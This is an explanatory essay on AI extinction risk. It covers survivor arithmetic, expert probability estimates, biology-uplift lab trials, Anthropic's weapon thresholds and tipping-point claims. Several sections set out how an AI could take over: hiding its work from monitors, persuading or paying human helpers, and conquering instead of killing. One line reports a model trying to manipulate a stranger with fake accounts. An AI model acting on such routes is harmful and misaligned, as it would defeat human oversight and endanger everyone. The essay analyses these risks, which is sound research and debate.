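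Some industrial gases warm the planet far more strongly than carbon dioxide does, and the team concluded that enough of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable, whereas people could survive ordinary climate change by moving, even to the poles. The team called this finding "a potential falsification of our hypothesis". Of the scenarios it considered, this one most clearly could kill everyone, but AI's role in it is the least obvious. Somebody would have to run an enormous industrial operation and hide it from international monitors, and the team admitted that it was unclear how AI would help.

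### How many survivors would be enough

A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and even one that killed 99.9999% would leave about 8,000. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species.

Those survivors might be in a hopeless position, though. If a disease killed 99.99% of people everywhere, a city of a million would have about 100 survivors, and nine out of ten villages of 1,000 people would have none. Survivors would have to find one another and learn to produce food. A community the disease never reached would be much better off because it would still have its families, farms and skills. How far a disease spreads therefore matters at least as much for extinction as the share of its victims it kills.

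Humanity could survive a disaster and still go extinct later. Vermeer's team acknowledged that a small, impoverished population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. It also noted that an attacker could combine threats, so that each had to kill only the people the others had missed. Even if nuclear war couldn't cause extinction by itself, then, it might still contribute to it. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a population could lose the ability to have children while many of its members were still alive. It would then die out unless somebody found a remedy.

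### Four things an AI would need

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need all of the following to cause extinction, and that its plan would fail if it lacked any of them:

1. The aim of causing human extinction.
2. Control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories.
3. The ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. The ability to keep operating without people, because it would still have survivors to deal with after society collapsed.

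Present systems fall well short of this. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. Mythos 5 tried to manipulate a stranger with fake accounts, a crude version of the third ability, but failed. The fourth is further off because AI still relies on people to make its chips and keep its electricity running.

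MIRI would dispute the first item on the list. Vermeer writes that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident, which seems right for those scenarios, but MIRI thinks people might die as a side effect of an AI's other projects. Such an AI wouldn't need the first item. It would need the second and fourth even more than an AI that set out to kill everyone would, because it would have to run a vast industrial economy by itself.

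### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise public awareness of these dangers, replied that Vermeer's team had overlooked an easier route. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. They use enough force to make the rest give up. The Netherlands, which had around nine million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after Germany bombed Rotterdam and killed about 1,150 people. An AI might need even less violence if it could mislead people or pay them to help.

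Once humans had permanently lost control, the AI wouldn't need a single weapon that could reach everybody, because it could use any means and take centuries. An isolated village might wait out a pandemic, but it probably couldn't hide indefinitely from an AI that controlled the rest of the planet.

The later history of the Netherlands partly supports this argument. The occupiers and their collaborators sent about 100,000 Dutch Jews to their deaths, many times the number killed in Rotterdam, which they could do because they controlled the country. But the occupation ended after five years, largely because other countries were still fighting. Nobody outside could rescue a world that an AI had conquered, though conquering the whole world is much harder than making one small country surrender.

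The Observatory's reply makes the arithmetic about survivors less reassuring, but it doesn't show that an AI in control would want to kill everyone. An AI secure in its power would have less reason to fear people, which weakens one of MIRI's reasons for expecting it to remove them. Such an AI might still want the resources people use, and Christiano's point about slight preferences would then matter a great deal.

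### Technology that doesn't exist yet

The Observatory also asked why a superintelligence would limit itself to the three dangers RAND chose. Somebody listing ways to destroy a city in 1900 would have left out nuclear weapons. An analysis of known technology can show what people or machines could do with it, but it can't show the limits of what an AI could do by inventing something new. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that it's possible to predict the result without knowing the method.

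This is a fair criticism of the RAND study, but it makes the extinction claim very hard to test. If every failed scenario shows only that the people who devised it weren't clever enough, no analysis could count against the claim. Sceptics reasonably ask for at least one concrete example of how an AI would kill everyone, but anyone who had a convincing one would have good reason not to publish it.

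An inventive AI would still need materials and energy, and it would have to run experiments, some of which faster thinking wouldn't speed up. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against treating exceptional performance on an intellectual task as evidence for a complete route to extinction, because each step needs its own evidence. An AI can prove a theorem, for instance, without a laboratory, a supply chain or anyone's cooperation.

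Researchers can test some of the smaller steps. In biology, they have measured whether AI helps untrained people do difficult practical work, and whether it can replace the rare experts who know how to develop something new.

### AI in the laboratory

AI has done very well on biology tests that involve only answering questions or working on a computer. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a co-author of a large laboratory trial writing for METR (2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The AI models alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

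The results were different for practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They chose models without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. Participants then spent up to eight weeks on five laboratory tasks relevant to virology, with no human guidance beyond initial training in safety and in using AI.

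The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), which is not a significant difference.

AI did seem to help people get part of the way. Its users had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.62 (a substantial benefit). Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference between the groups.

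Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

According to METR, the result surprised most of the experts and superforecasters who had tried to predict it, and several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. The co-author warns against reading too much into it, because many participants may have been slow to learn how to use AI well, and 40% never uploaded an image, though doing so might have helped them find their mistakes. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people's full attention for more than a year. AI companies released four new leading models during the trial, and today's models are much more capable than any of those. The co-author recommends repeating such trials about every six months.

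Even a novice who completed every task in the trial would be nowhere near able to kill everyone. The trial is more useful as evidence about physical work, for which RAND's hypothetical AI would need robots or human helpers. In 2025, willing helpers with no training achieved little with AI's advice. Nobody has run a comparable trial on whether AI helps teams of experts invent something new. Such a trial would be a better guide to the most serious dangers, but much harder to organise.

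### Anthropic's two thresholds

AI companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and deciding whether to release it, so they rely on quicker tests. Anthropic judges the results against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could do the work of the rare experts whose knowledge is the main limit on developing new weapons.

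Anthropic treats its leading 2026 models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it has become less sure that they fall short of CB-2. In June it called this "a much less clear judgment" for Mythos 5 than for previous models. It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again "with some uncertainty". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) updated the threshold for new weapons between the two assessments, so the company may have held the two models to slightly different standards.

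The CB-1 judgement does not necessarily conflict with the laboratory trial, in which AI barely helped novices finish, because the trial used models from a year earlier and a company can sensibly apply safeguards before it has proof that a model is dangerous. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same model, which the public can use only with strong biology safeguards. Organisations have to apply for access to the less restricted version.

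*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the results behind the latest judgement. Anthropic gave teams research problems and asked graders to score their reports. The graders estimated that reproducing the reports without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. In one of the two scenarios, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. But no report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mythos 5.2 was very good at searching the literature and analysing data, but much worse at judging which details mattered or whether an idea was new.

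That weakness is evidence against present AI being able to invent a decisive weapon. It may not last, since later models have often lacked the weaknesses of earlier ones. A model that reached CB-2 would still face the problem of isolated survivors, but the possibility of unfamiliar weapons would be much harder to dismiss as speculation.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 hasn't reached CB-2 but wants Anthropic to say what result would have changed its conclusion. He expects that somebody will eventually find a way around the models' present failings, and he isn't convinced that tests like these will give any warning before that happens.

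## Where the probability estimates come from

No test can yet measure how likely a future AI is to kill everyone, so the percentages that people quote come from judgement.

### What a figure like 10% means

Nobody can check a 10% chance of human extinction the way they can check a 10% chance of rain. A weather forecaster is doing well if it rains on about one in ten of the days given a 10% chance. There is no similar record for human extinction, because it has never happened, could happen only once, and would leave nobody to check the estimates.

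An estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction is a degree of belief. Someone who says 10% is about as confident that AI will kill everyone as they would be of drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten without looking. Two people can reach different numbers from the same evidence without either making a mistake in arithmetic, but each person's own numbers have to be consistent. For example, someone who gives extinction 10% has to give "extinction or disempowerment" at least 10%.

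*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) concedes that nobody has an "objective" probability of doom, but argues that experts' estimates are still useful for setting priorities. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that a 10% P(doom) can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty" inside an AI company, while people outside increasingly hear it as a safety alarm. The outsiders have a point, because being very unsure whether a technology will kill everyone is itself alarming.

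### What the best-known figures refer to

The table sorts prominent estimates by predicted outcome, time frame, and assumption. Many come from interviews or social media posts, which rarely state all three. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the statement behind Bengio's estimate.

| Who | Estimate | Outcome | By when | Assumption |
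|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's leaders | Above 90% | Extinction | Not stated | Governments don't step in |
| Geoffrey Irving, 2026 | About 50% | "We all die" | Not stated | Smarter-than-human AI exists |
| Paul Christiano, 2023 | 46% | Humanity has irreversibly "messed up" its future | Within 10 years of powerful AI | Powerful AI exists |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | Not stated |
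| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | 20% | It "turns out catastrophic" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Extinction | Not stated | Not stated |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic, 2026 | Over 10% | Extinction | Within a decade | Not stated |
| Joe Carlsmith, 2021 | 5% | Humans permanently lose power | By 2070 | None |
| Yann LeCun | Close to zero | Existential catastrophe | Not stated | Not stated |

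Only four of the nine estimates are for extinction alone. Amodei has also given a 10–25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which could describe a permanent dictatorship or a war with billions of survivors. Christiano's 46% covers every way people might ruin their future soon after building powerful AI. He put the chance of an AI takeover at only about 20%.

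The estimates depend just as much on their assumptions. Suppose someone gives extinction a 50% chance if superintelligence is built, and thinks there is a 30% chance that anybody builds it in the next ten years. That person would put the chance of extinction for the decade at 15%. Irving and Hubinger may therefore disagree much less than their figures of 50% and 10% suggest.

### Surveys of AI researchers

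Surveys at least ask many people the same question. Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in October 2023. They emailed 18,459 working addresses of people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. Those who got a question about extinction saw one of three versions:

| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
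|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome, because humans can't control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI causing the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

News stories often quote the 14.4% next to the total of 2,778, but it comes from 655 people.

In the second row, the researchers who read about loss of control gave higher answers. This is inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, and it can't be more likely than all of them together. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. Psychologists have found the same mistake in people's judgments about many other topics.

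The means are so much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high numbers. Five people who answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 15% and 60% would have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.6%. If the highest answer were 90% instead, the mean would rise to 22.6% and the median wouldn't change. The median better describes a typical researcher, but the mean is more useful to someone who thinks every researcher is equally likely to be right, because it gives some weight to the possibility that the most worried researchers are right.

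About 85% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted didn't take part, and including their views could change the result a lot. If those who didn't take part would have given a mean answer of 5% to the 100-year question, the mean for everyone contacted would be about 6%. The researchers tried to avoid attracting mainly worried people by describing the survey vaguely and offering $50, and their checks found no sign of a large bias. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a similar survey from 2019, found that people who replied had weaker publication records on average and were more likely to work at universities than people who didn't. These differences don't show which group was more worried.

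Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave extinction or disempowerment a median probability of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. This may be because thinking about AI risk makes people worry, or because worried people think about it more.

The wording of a question can change probability estimates enormously. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites a study in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. When the question included the odds of other unlikely events, their answers fell by a factor of nearly a million. Wording presumably affects AI researchers less, but nobody knows how much less.

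An event at Harvard in March 2026 shows how self-selection can affect these estimates. Soares gave a talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then answered questions from the physicist Greg Kestin and the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how 89 people answered almost the same question that Grace and colleagues had asked. Before the talk, their median estimate was 50%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. These people had chosen to attend a talk on extinction risk from AI. The question also included the assumption that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which would push answers up.

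The median after the event was 70%, but this exaggerates how much the hour of discussion changed the audience's views. 61% of them gave the same answer as before, and the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The survey offered broad ranges such as 40–60%, so a few people moving up one range could move the median up a range too. Among the ten who called themselves experts, nobody became more worried and two became less so.

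### Forecasting tournaments

To get more careful answers, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament paid experts and superforecasters to make predictions, explain their reasoning and try to change one another's minds from June to October 2022. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. They disagreed most about AI. The AI experts' median for extinction caused by AI was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

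Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion hardly changed the views of either superforecasters or experts. The two groups disagreed partly about whether AI would become powerful at all. When superforecasters assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, their estimates more than quadrupled but remained below the experts'.

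The experts weren't a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long considered AI a major threat, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts also dropped out, and those who stayed were probably the most motivated. The superforecasters had earned their reputation on questions that resolve within about two years, where it works well to assume that things will mostly carry on as usual. That assumption could be badly wrong over eighty years.

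*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the experts and superforecasters did about equally well on 38 of the tournament's resolved short-term questions. But both groups underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the experts had given chances of 21%, 25% and 44% to the results that language models achieved on three tests. The superforecasters had given those results chances of 9%, 7% and 20%.

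Later panels have made similar mistakes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts who regularly answer new questions. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven of the most famous problems in mathematics. It happened in 2026. The researchers in Grace's 2023 survey had expected AI to take 27 years to solve such a problem, though their question ruled out human help.

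This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that depend on slow AI progress. It doesn't follow that the risk of extinction is higher by any particular amount, since someone who was wrong about mathematics could still be right that people will keep AI under control.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's newest forecasts of disaster, made in May and June 2026. Disaster here means AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period, a much lower threshold than extinction. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert gives this a 1% chance by 2050 and a 2% chance by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030, the median estimates are 5% and 10%.

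Almost any sudden extinction would count as such a disaster, so an expert who puts the chance of the disaster at 10% should put the chance of extinction lower. But an AI takeover that left people alive wouldn't count, so these forecasts can't replace estimates of existential catastrophe. The same experts give a median 62% chance of a smaller AI-driven disaster by 2050, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Some expect such events to lead to protective rules before anything worse happens, much as Carlsmith hopes.

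Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts. The other half comes from each expert's own uncertainty, which a single percentage does not show.

### Why experts disagree

One explanation for the disagreement among AI experts is that many of them don't know the arguments about AI risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Their opinions fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI. The other group saw advanced AI as an agent that might develop drives of its own.

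Many respondents knew little about basic ideas in AI safety. When Field asked about instrumental convergence, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it at least fairly well. A third had at most heard of even the alignment problem. Among those who knew the idea of "scalable oversight" well, which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

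Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Unfamiliarity probably explains some of the scepticism, but the survey is weak evidence for his claim. The link between familiarity and worry could arise just as easily because worried people choose to study AI safety. Field also recruited most of the safety researchers through an AI safety fellowship, whose members would already know the vocabulary and be worried. Only about 10% of the people he emailed replied.

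His own experiment also counts against the idea that ignorance is the main obstacle. Participants read a short passage about AI, in most cases a warning, and hardly changed their minds. A clear explanation should have done more if they simply lacked information, though a few pages may be too little to make up for years of unfamiliarity. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. About half of the participants agreed that advanced AI would develop a drive for self-preservation, though most didn't know the term "instrumental convergence".

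*Why They Disagree*, first released in December 2025, examines the arguments behind disagreements about existential risk. Koçak, Puranam and Truong used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones to find where their reasoning diverged. About 40% of the underlying disagreements were about cause and effect, 26% about what will happen, 19% about present facts, and 11% about values.

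LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of doom at 99.9%, both think extinction would be unacceptable and broadly agree about what AI can do now. But LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, and people's own AI assistants to protect them from hostile systems as spam filters protect them from junk mail. Yampolskiy thinks nobody can keep a self-modifying system free of errors for a hundred years, and that a single failure could cause human extinction.

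Podcast guests aren't a random sample of experts either, and the reasons people give in an interview may not be the ones that convinced them. But *Why They Disagree* cites another project that reached a similar conclusion by a very different method. It brought opposing experts together for months. Few changed their minds, and they too disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts.

In principle, evidence can settle disagreements about causes and forecasts more easily than disagreements about values, but it is hard to find evidence that arrives in time. In the 2022 tournament, the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-term predictions. If both groups expect the same events over the next few years, those events won't show which group was right about extinction.

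### Whether agreement among developers is evidence

Many people who build AI think it could kill everyone, but people who work at AI companies aren't a random sample. Former OpenAI employees who were worried about safety founded Anthropic, and the company attracts staff who share that worry. Its safety researchers would probably agree that the risk is serious whether it was 1% or 30%, so their agreement is weak evidence for either figure.

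Selection can also work in the opposite direction. Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone is unlikely to take a job building it, and Coxon gave one up. Kestin and Soares point out that this could make AI researchers' estimates too low. In Grace's survey, researchers in industry and at universities both had a median of 5%, so working for a company made little difference there. But most of the industry researchers didn't work on safety at a leading AI company, so the comparison can't show whether estimates differ inside those companies.

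The estimates aren't independent, either. Hinton has said that his own reasoning gives him a figure above 50%, but he lowers it to 10–20% because other experts disagree. Averaging his published figure with LeCun's therefore counts the sceptics' views twice. Colleagues who have read the same essays and debated them with each other may likewise be repeating one opinion many times.

A change of mind is better evidence, especially when it is uncomfortable. Hinton and Bengio spent decades developing neural networks and had good reason to be proud of them, but both became publicly alarmed in 2023. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, wasn't persuaded. It is therefore hard to claim that the fear comes from not understanding the technology, or that everyone who understands it is afraid.

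### Using the numbers in a decision

Some decisions don't require an exact figure. Suppose better testing would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. With eight billion people alive, the testing would save 80 million lives on average if the risk is 10%, and about three million if it is 0.38%, the superforecasters' estimate. Two people whose estimates differ by a factor of 26 could therefore both support the testing.

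It is harder to decide whether to delay superintelligence for a long time. Counting only people already alive, the earlier comparison favoured a ten-year wait when the risk was above about 14%. Hinton's range of 10–20% spans that threshold, and he could hardly be expected to narrow it. A single P(doom) is therefore too imprecise to base this decision on.

Governments also need to know what would change the risk. The 2026 forecasts are more useful for that because the experts gave separate answers for slow and rapid progress. They put the chance of an AI disaster killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 five times higher if progress is rapid. Their main reason was that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt, which is an argument for slowing down. But the experts compared two scenarios and did not assess laws that might slow progress. A law that held back only the most careful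 companies might slow progress and still leave careless companies in the lead.

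## What "tipping point" claims, and whether the present is one

Laws that slow AI can help only while people can still slow it. In September 2026, several writers suggested that AI had reached a point after which events would be much harder to steer. Some called it a tipping point, a term with a fairly exact meaning in science, while others used looser terms that only sound similar.

### Where the phrase comes from

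The political scientist Morton Grodzins coined "tipping point" in 1957 to describe a change in some white neighbourhoods in the United States as black families moved in. *Measures of Tipping Points, Robustness, and Path Dependence* (Bramson, 2008) explains that he meant the level of non-white residents at which "white flight" began. The economist Thomas Schelling later extended the idea to other kinds of group behaviour.

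A simplified example shows how a small change can have such a large effect. Imagine a street with 100 white families. The least tolerant moves out once the street has one black family, the next once it has two, and so on, and a black family buys each house that comes up for sale. Then one black family moves into a newly built house. Every white family eventually leaves, though 99 of the 100 would have stayed if there had been only one black family on the street. If the second-least tolerant family had stayed until there were three black families, only one white family would have left.

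Malcolm Gladwell's *The Tipping Point* (2000) made the phrase famous. Gladwell mostly used it for events that make an unusual thing popular, such as Hush Puppies shoes. From about 2005, climate scientists adopted it for abrupt changes such as the loss of Arctic ice, but they didn't all mean the same thing by it. James Hansen warned that Earth was approaching a tipping point that people could still influence. Gabrielle Walker defined a tipping point as the moment when a system's internal dynamics begin to drive a change that outside forces had been driving. Bramson thinks Hansen and Walker may have been talking past each other.

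*Defining tipping points for social-ecological systems scholarship* (Milkoreit, Hodbod and colleagues, 2018) reduces 23 features found in scientists' definitions to four: the system has more than one stable state, the change between states is abrupt, feedback inside the system drives the change, and the change is hard to reverse. *Automated Detection and Structuring of Social Tipping Point Evidence* (Perera, Abaeiani and colleagues, 2026) uses three: nonlinear change (an effect out of proportion to its cause), self-reinforcing feedback and limited reversibility.

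A chair has all of these features. If someone leans back slightly and then relaxes, the chair drops back onto all four legs. Past the balance point, it falls backwards. The further it tips, the more strongly gravity turns it, and it won't stand up again by itself.

A savings account also grows through feedback, because interest earns interest, but it has no tipping point. It grows the same way in its fortieth year as in its first. Perera and colleagues stress that a claim about tipping needs evidence of the feedback itself, not only of fast change. They also report that whether a tipping point shows up can depend on the period researchers examine.

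### Who applies it to AI

*The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME in September 2026, described growing alarm inside the AI industry and the struggle to turn warnings into action. This suggests that people's willingness to act was tipping, not the technology. *AI Is at a Turning Point* (Bengio, 2026), published in the same magazine six days earlier, said that recent cybersecurity incidents had given "a real-world preview" of losing control of AI. *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (Bensinger and Seetharaman, 2026), a Reuters report, described "cascading events" at the largest AI companies. Calling the present a turning point is a weaker claim than calling it a tipping point, because a later turn can undo a change of direction.

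The heads of two AI companies had already gone much further. Klainerman quotes Elon Musk, who said in February 2025 that "we are on the event horizon of the singularity", and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who said in June 2025 that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return.

Others have used images of danger or urgency. Ord called his book *The Precipice* because he thinks humanity is passing along the edge of a cliff. Newsweek reported that Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a speech in early December 2026. A November essay in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

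People who call the present a tipping point may mean that AI progress has become self-sustaining, that public opinion has shifted, or that this is the last chance to act. These claims don't all fit together well, because if AI is already past the point of no return, the last chance to act has gone.

### Has AI progress become self-sustaining?

AI is improving fast. METR's assessment of Anthropic also provides evidence of feedback, since it suggests that AI now speeds up its own improvement.

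AI progress would tip if it started accelerating without any further push from people. In the simple model of an intelligence explosion, that happens if *r*, which measures the returns to research, is above 1, and nobody knows whether it is. An AI that helps with research isn't yet evidence of a threshold, because it might just make progress faster, as a higher interest rate makes savings grow faster.

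People could also still stop it, because those who provide the chips, electricity and large sums of money that AI research needs could withhold them. Klainerman doesn't think AI has come close to the event horizon, because people still direct the improvements.

Altman could still be right, but he made the claim before the acceleration that METR measured. His event horizon metaphor also makes the claim hard to check because, according to physicists, a traveller falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing special while crossing the horizon.

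The race between companies fits the definition better than AI's own improvement does. When one company releases a better model, its rivals spend more to catch up, and then the first company spends more to stay ahead. International Business Times' *AI Is Doing More Of The Work Behind New AI Models* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, called for a coordinated slowdown in September 2026. A coordinated slowdown makes sense if companies can still slow down, but only together. So the race may be self-sustaining and hard to leave, but an enforceable agreement could end it.

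### Has public opinion tipped?

Opinion can change abruptly through feedback, since each person who speaks out makes it easier for the next. Garfinkle (2026) argues in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream* that the warnings of September 2026 weren't new, but people had finally become scared enough to believe them. Coxon's posts had more than 170 million views within days, and other Anthropic researchers backed him.

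There is some evidence that norms can tip. Perera and colleagues cite experiments in which a committed minority, about a quarter of the group, was enough to overturn an established norm. Those groups were small, though, and a country might behave differently. Milkoreit and colleagues give the change in attitudes to same-sex marriage as an example of a social tipping point on a much larger scale.

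They also point out that opinions can revert, fashions can return, and people can undo revolutions. It is too early to tell whether the change in attitudes to AI will last. A post's view count measures attention, and many people who read a warning don't believe it. A jump in worry about AI in September 2026 that faded by the following summer would be a scare, not a tipping point. New laws, agencies or treaties would make the change harder to reverse, so they would be better evidence of a tipping point than headlines.

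### Is this the last chance to act?

There can be a last chance to act without a tipping point. If the last train leaves at midnight, a passenger who arrives five minutes later has missed it, even though no feedback was involved.

For AI, the deadline might be the day somebody switches on a system that can resist correction. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a day if companies keep going, and Irving thinks what people do in the next two to ten years will decide the outcome. If they are right, the tipping point is still ahead. Global Tipping Points' *Key concepts* (2023) separates the threshold from the moment of crossing it and from the changes that follow. Someone who says "AI is at a tipping point" could mean any of these, but people can prevent the crossing only if it hasn't happened yet.

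The claim that this is the last chance matters most for extinction, but it is the hardest to test. Nobody has crossed the threshold before, so nobody knows where it is. Someone who says in 2026 that time is running out could be right or ten years early.

There may also be no deadline. In the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people lose influence gradually as AI takes over their work. Acting in 2027 would then be better than acting in 2030, but no particular year would be the last chance.

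By the scientific definition, then, nobody has shown that the present is a tipping point, though it may be the approach to one.

### The hinge of history

The time just before a tipping point would be unusually important, because people could still choose the outcome. Philosophers have debated a broader version of this idea. In 2011 Derek Parfit wrote, "We live during the hinge of history." He thought humanity would survive "its most dangerous and decisive period" if people acted wisely over the next few centuries, and that their descendants could then spread through the galaxy.

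Parfit's hinge requires only that people living now have far more influence over the long-term future than people at other times. It doesn't depend on feedback. It also lasts for centuries, so it doesn't support the idea that 2026 is a decisive year.

*Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) describes two views that could support the claim. The "Time of Perils" view, named after a term from the astronomer Carl Sagan, is that humanity has gained the power to destroy itself but not yet the wisdom to avoid doing so. The "Value Lock-In" view, which MacAskill associates with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, is that somebody will soon be able to fix the values that govern the rest of history, most likely by building a superintelligence.

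Ord makes the case from danger, arguing that since the invention of nuclear weapons, humanity has posed a greater threat to its own survival than nature has. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, and attributes almost two thirds of that risk to misaligned AI. A risk that high can't last for long, because if it stayed at one in six every century, humanity would have only a 16% chance of getting through ten centuries. Within a few centuries, people will either reduce the risk or not survive.

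Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, says this could be "the most important century". He argues that AI could automate scientific research, compress a huge amount of progress into a short time, and lead to a stable civilization spread across the galaxy. To people who find this too strange to believe, he replies that every view of the future is strange. Even if spreading through the galaxy takes another 100,000 years, he argues, everyone alive today lives at the very beginning of humanity's history. The view that humanity will never spread that far is also remarkable, because it implies that something must stop it.

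Economic growth gives another reason to think the present is unusual. The world economy grows by about 3.5% a year. MacAskill calculates that if it grew by even 2% a year for 10,000 years, each atom in the galaxy would have to produce 10^19 times the world's current output. Growth must therefore slow eventually, which makes the present period exceptional. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument for the hinge claim. But fast growth could continue for several more centuries, so the argument applies to those centuries as well as this one.

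### How strong the evidence would have to be

MacAskill nevertheless thinks the claim is probably false. His main argument begins with a prior, the probability a claim should get before looking at the specific evidence for it. A random Scot has about a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being among the 100 funniest people in Scotland. Similarly, if humanity lasts a million years, or 10,000 centuries, a random century has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the most influential.

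The calculation is easier with odds. A prior of 1 in 10,000 means odds of 1 to 9,999, and a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. To get from one to the other, the evidence has to multiply the odds by

9,999 ÷ 9 ≈ 1,111

In other words, people must be about 1,100 times more likely to see this evidence if they live in the most influential century than if they don't. By comparison, MacAskill says a statistically significant result in an ordinary medical trial might favour its hypothesis by about 3 to 1, and that statisticians call 100 to 1 "decisive".

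The table shows how much depends on the number of centuries in the comparison.

| Centuries compared | Prior | Evidence needed to reach 10% | Result if the evidence is 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | None | 92% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 111 to 1 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,111 to 1 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 11,111 to 1 | 0.1% |

*Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019), an earlier version of the argument, used a prior of 1 in 100,000. After considering the evidence, MacAskill put the probability between 0.1% and 1%, but called these numbers "very made-up and very unstable". His later chapter compares people instead of centuries. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the prior chance of being among the million most influential is one in 100 million, about the same as winning the lottery.

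MacAskill argues that someone who concludes that they live at the most important time in history should first suspect their own reasoning. He compares the hinge claim to finding a pack of cards in perfect order. Any particular order of a shuffled pack is extremely unlikely, and people don't usually doubt the order they see, but a perfect order suggests that nobody shuffled the pack. People notice the events around them more than those of other periods, and people who want more work on extinction risks may be too ready to believe that the risks are high.

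### Earlier generations who thought their time decisive

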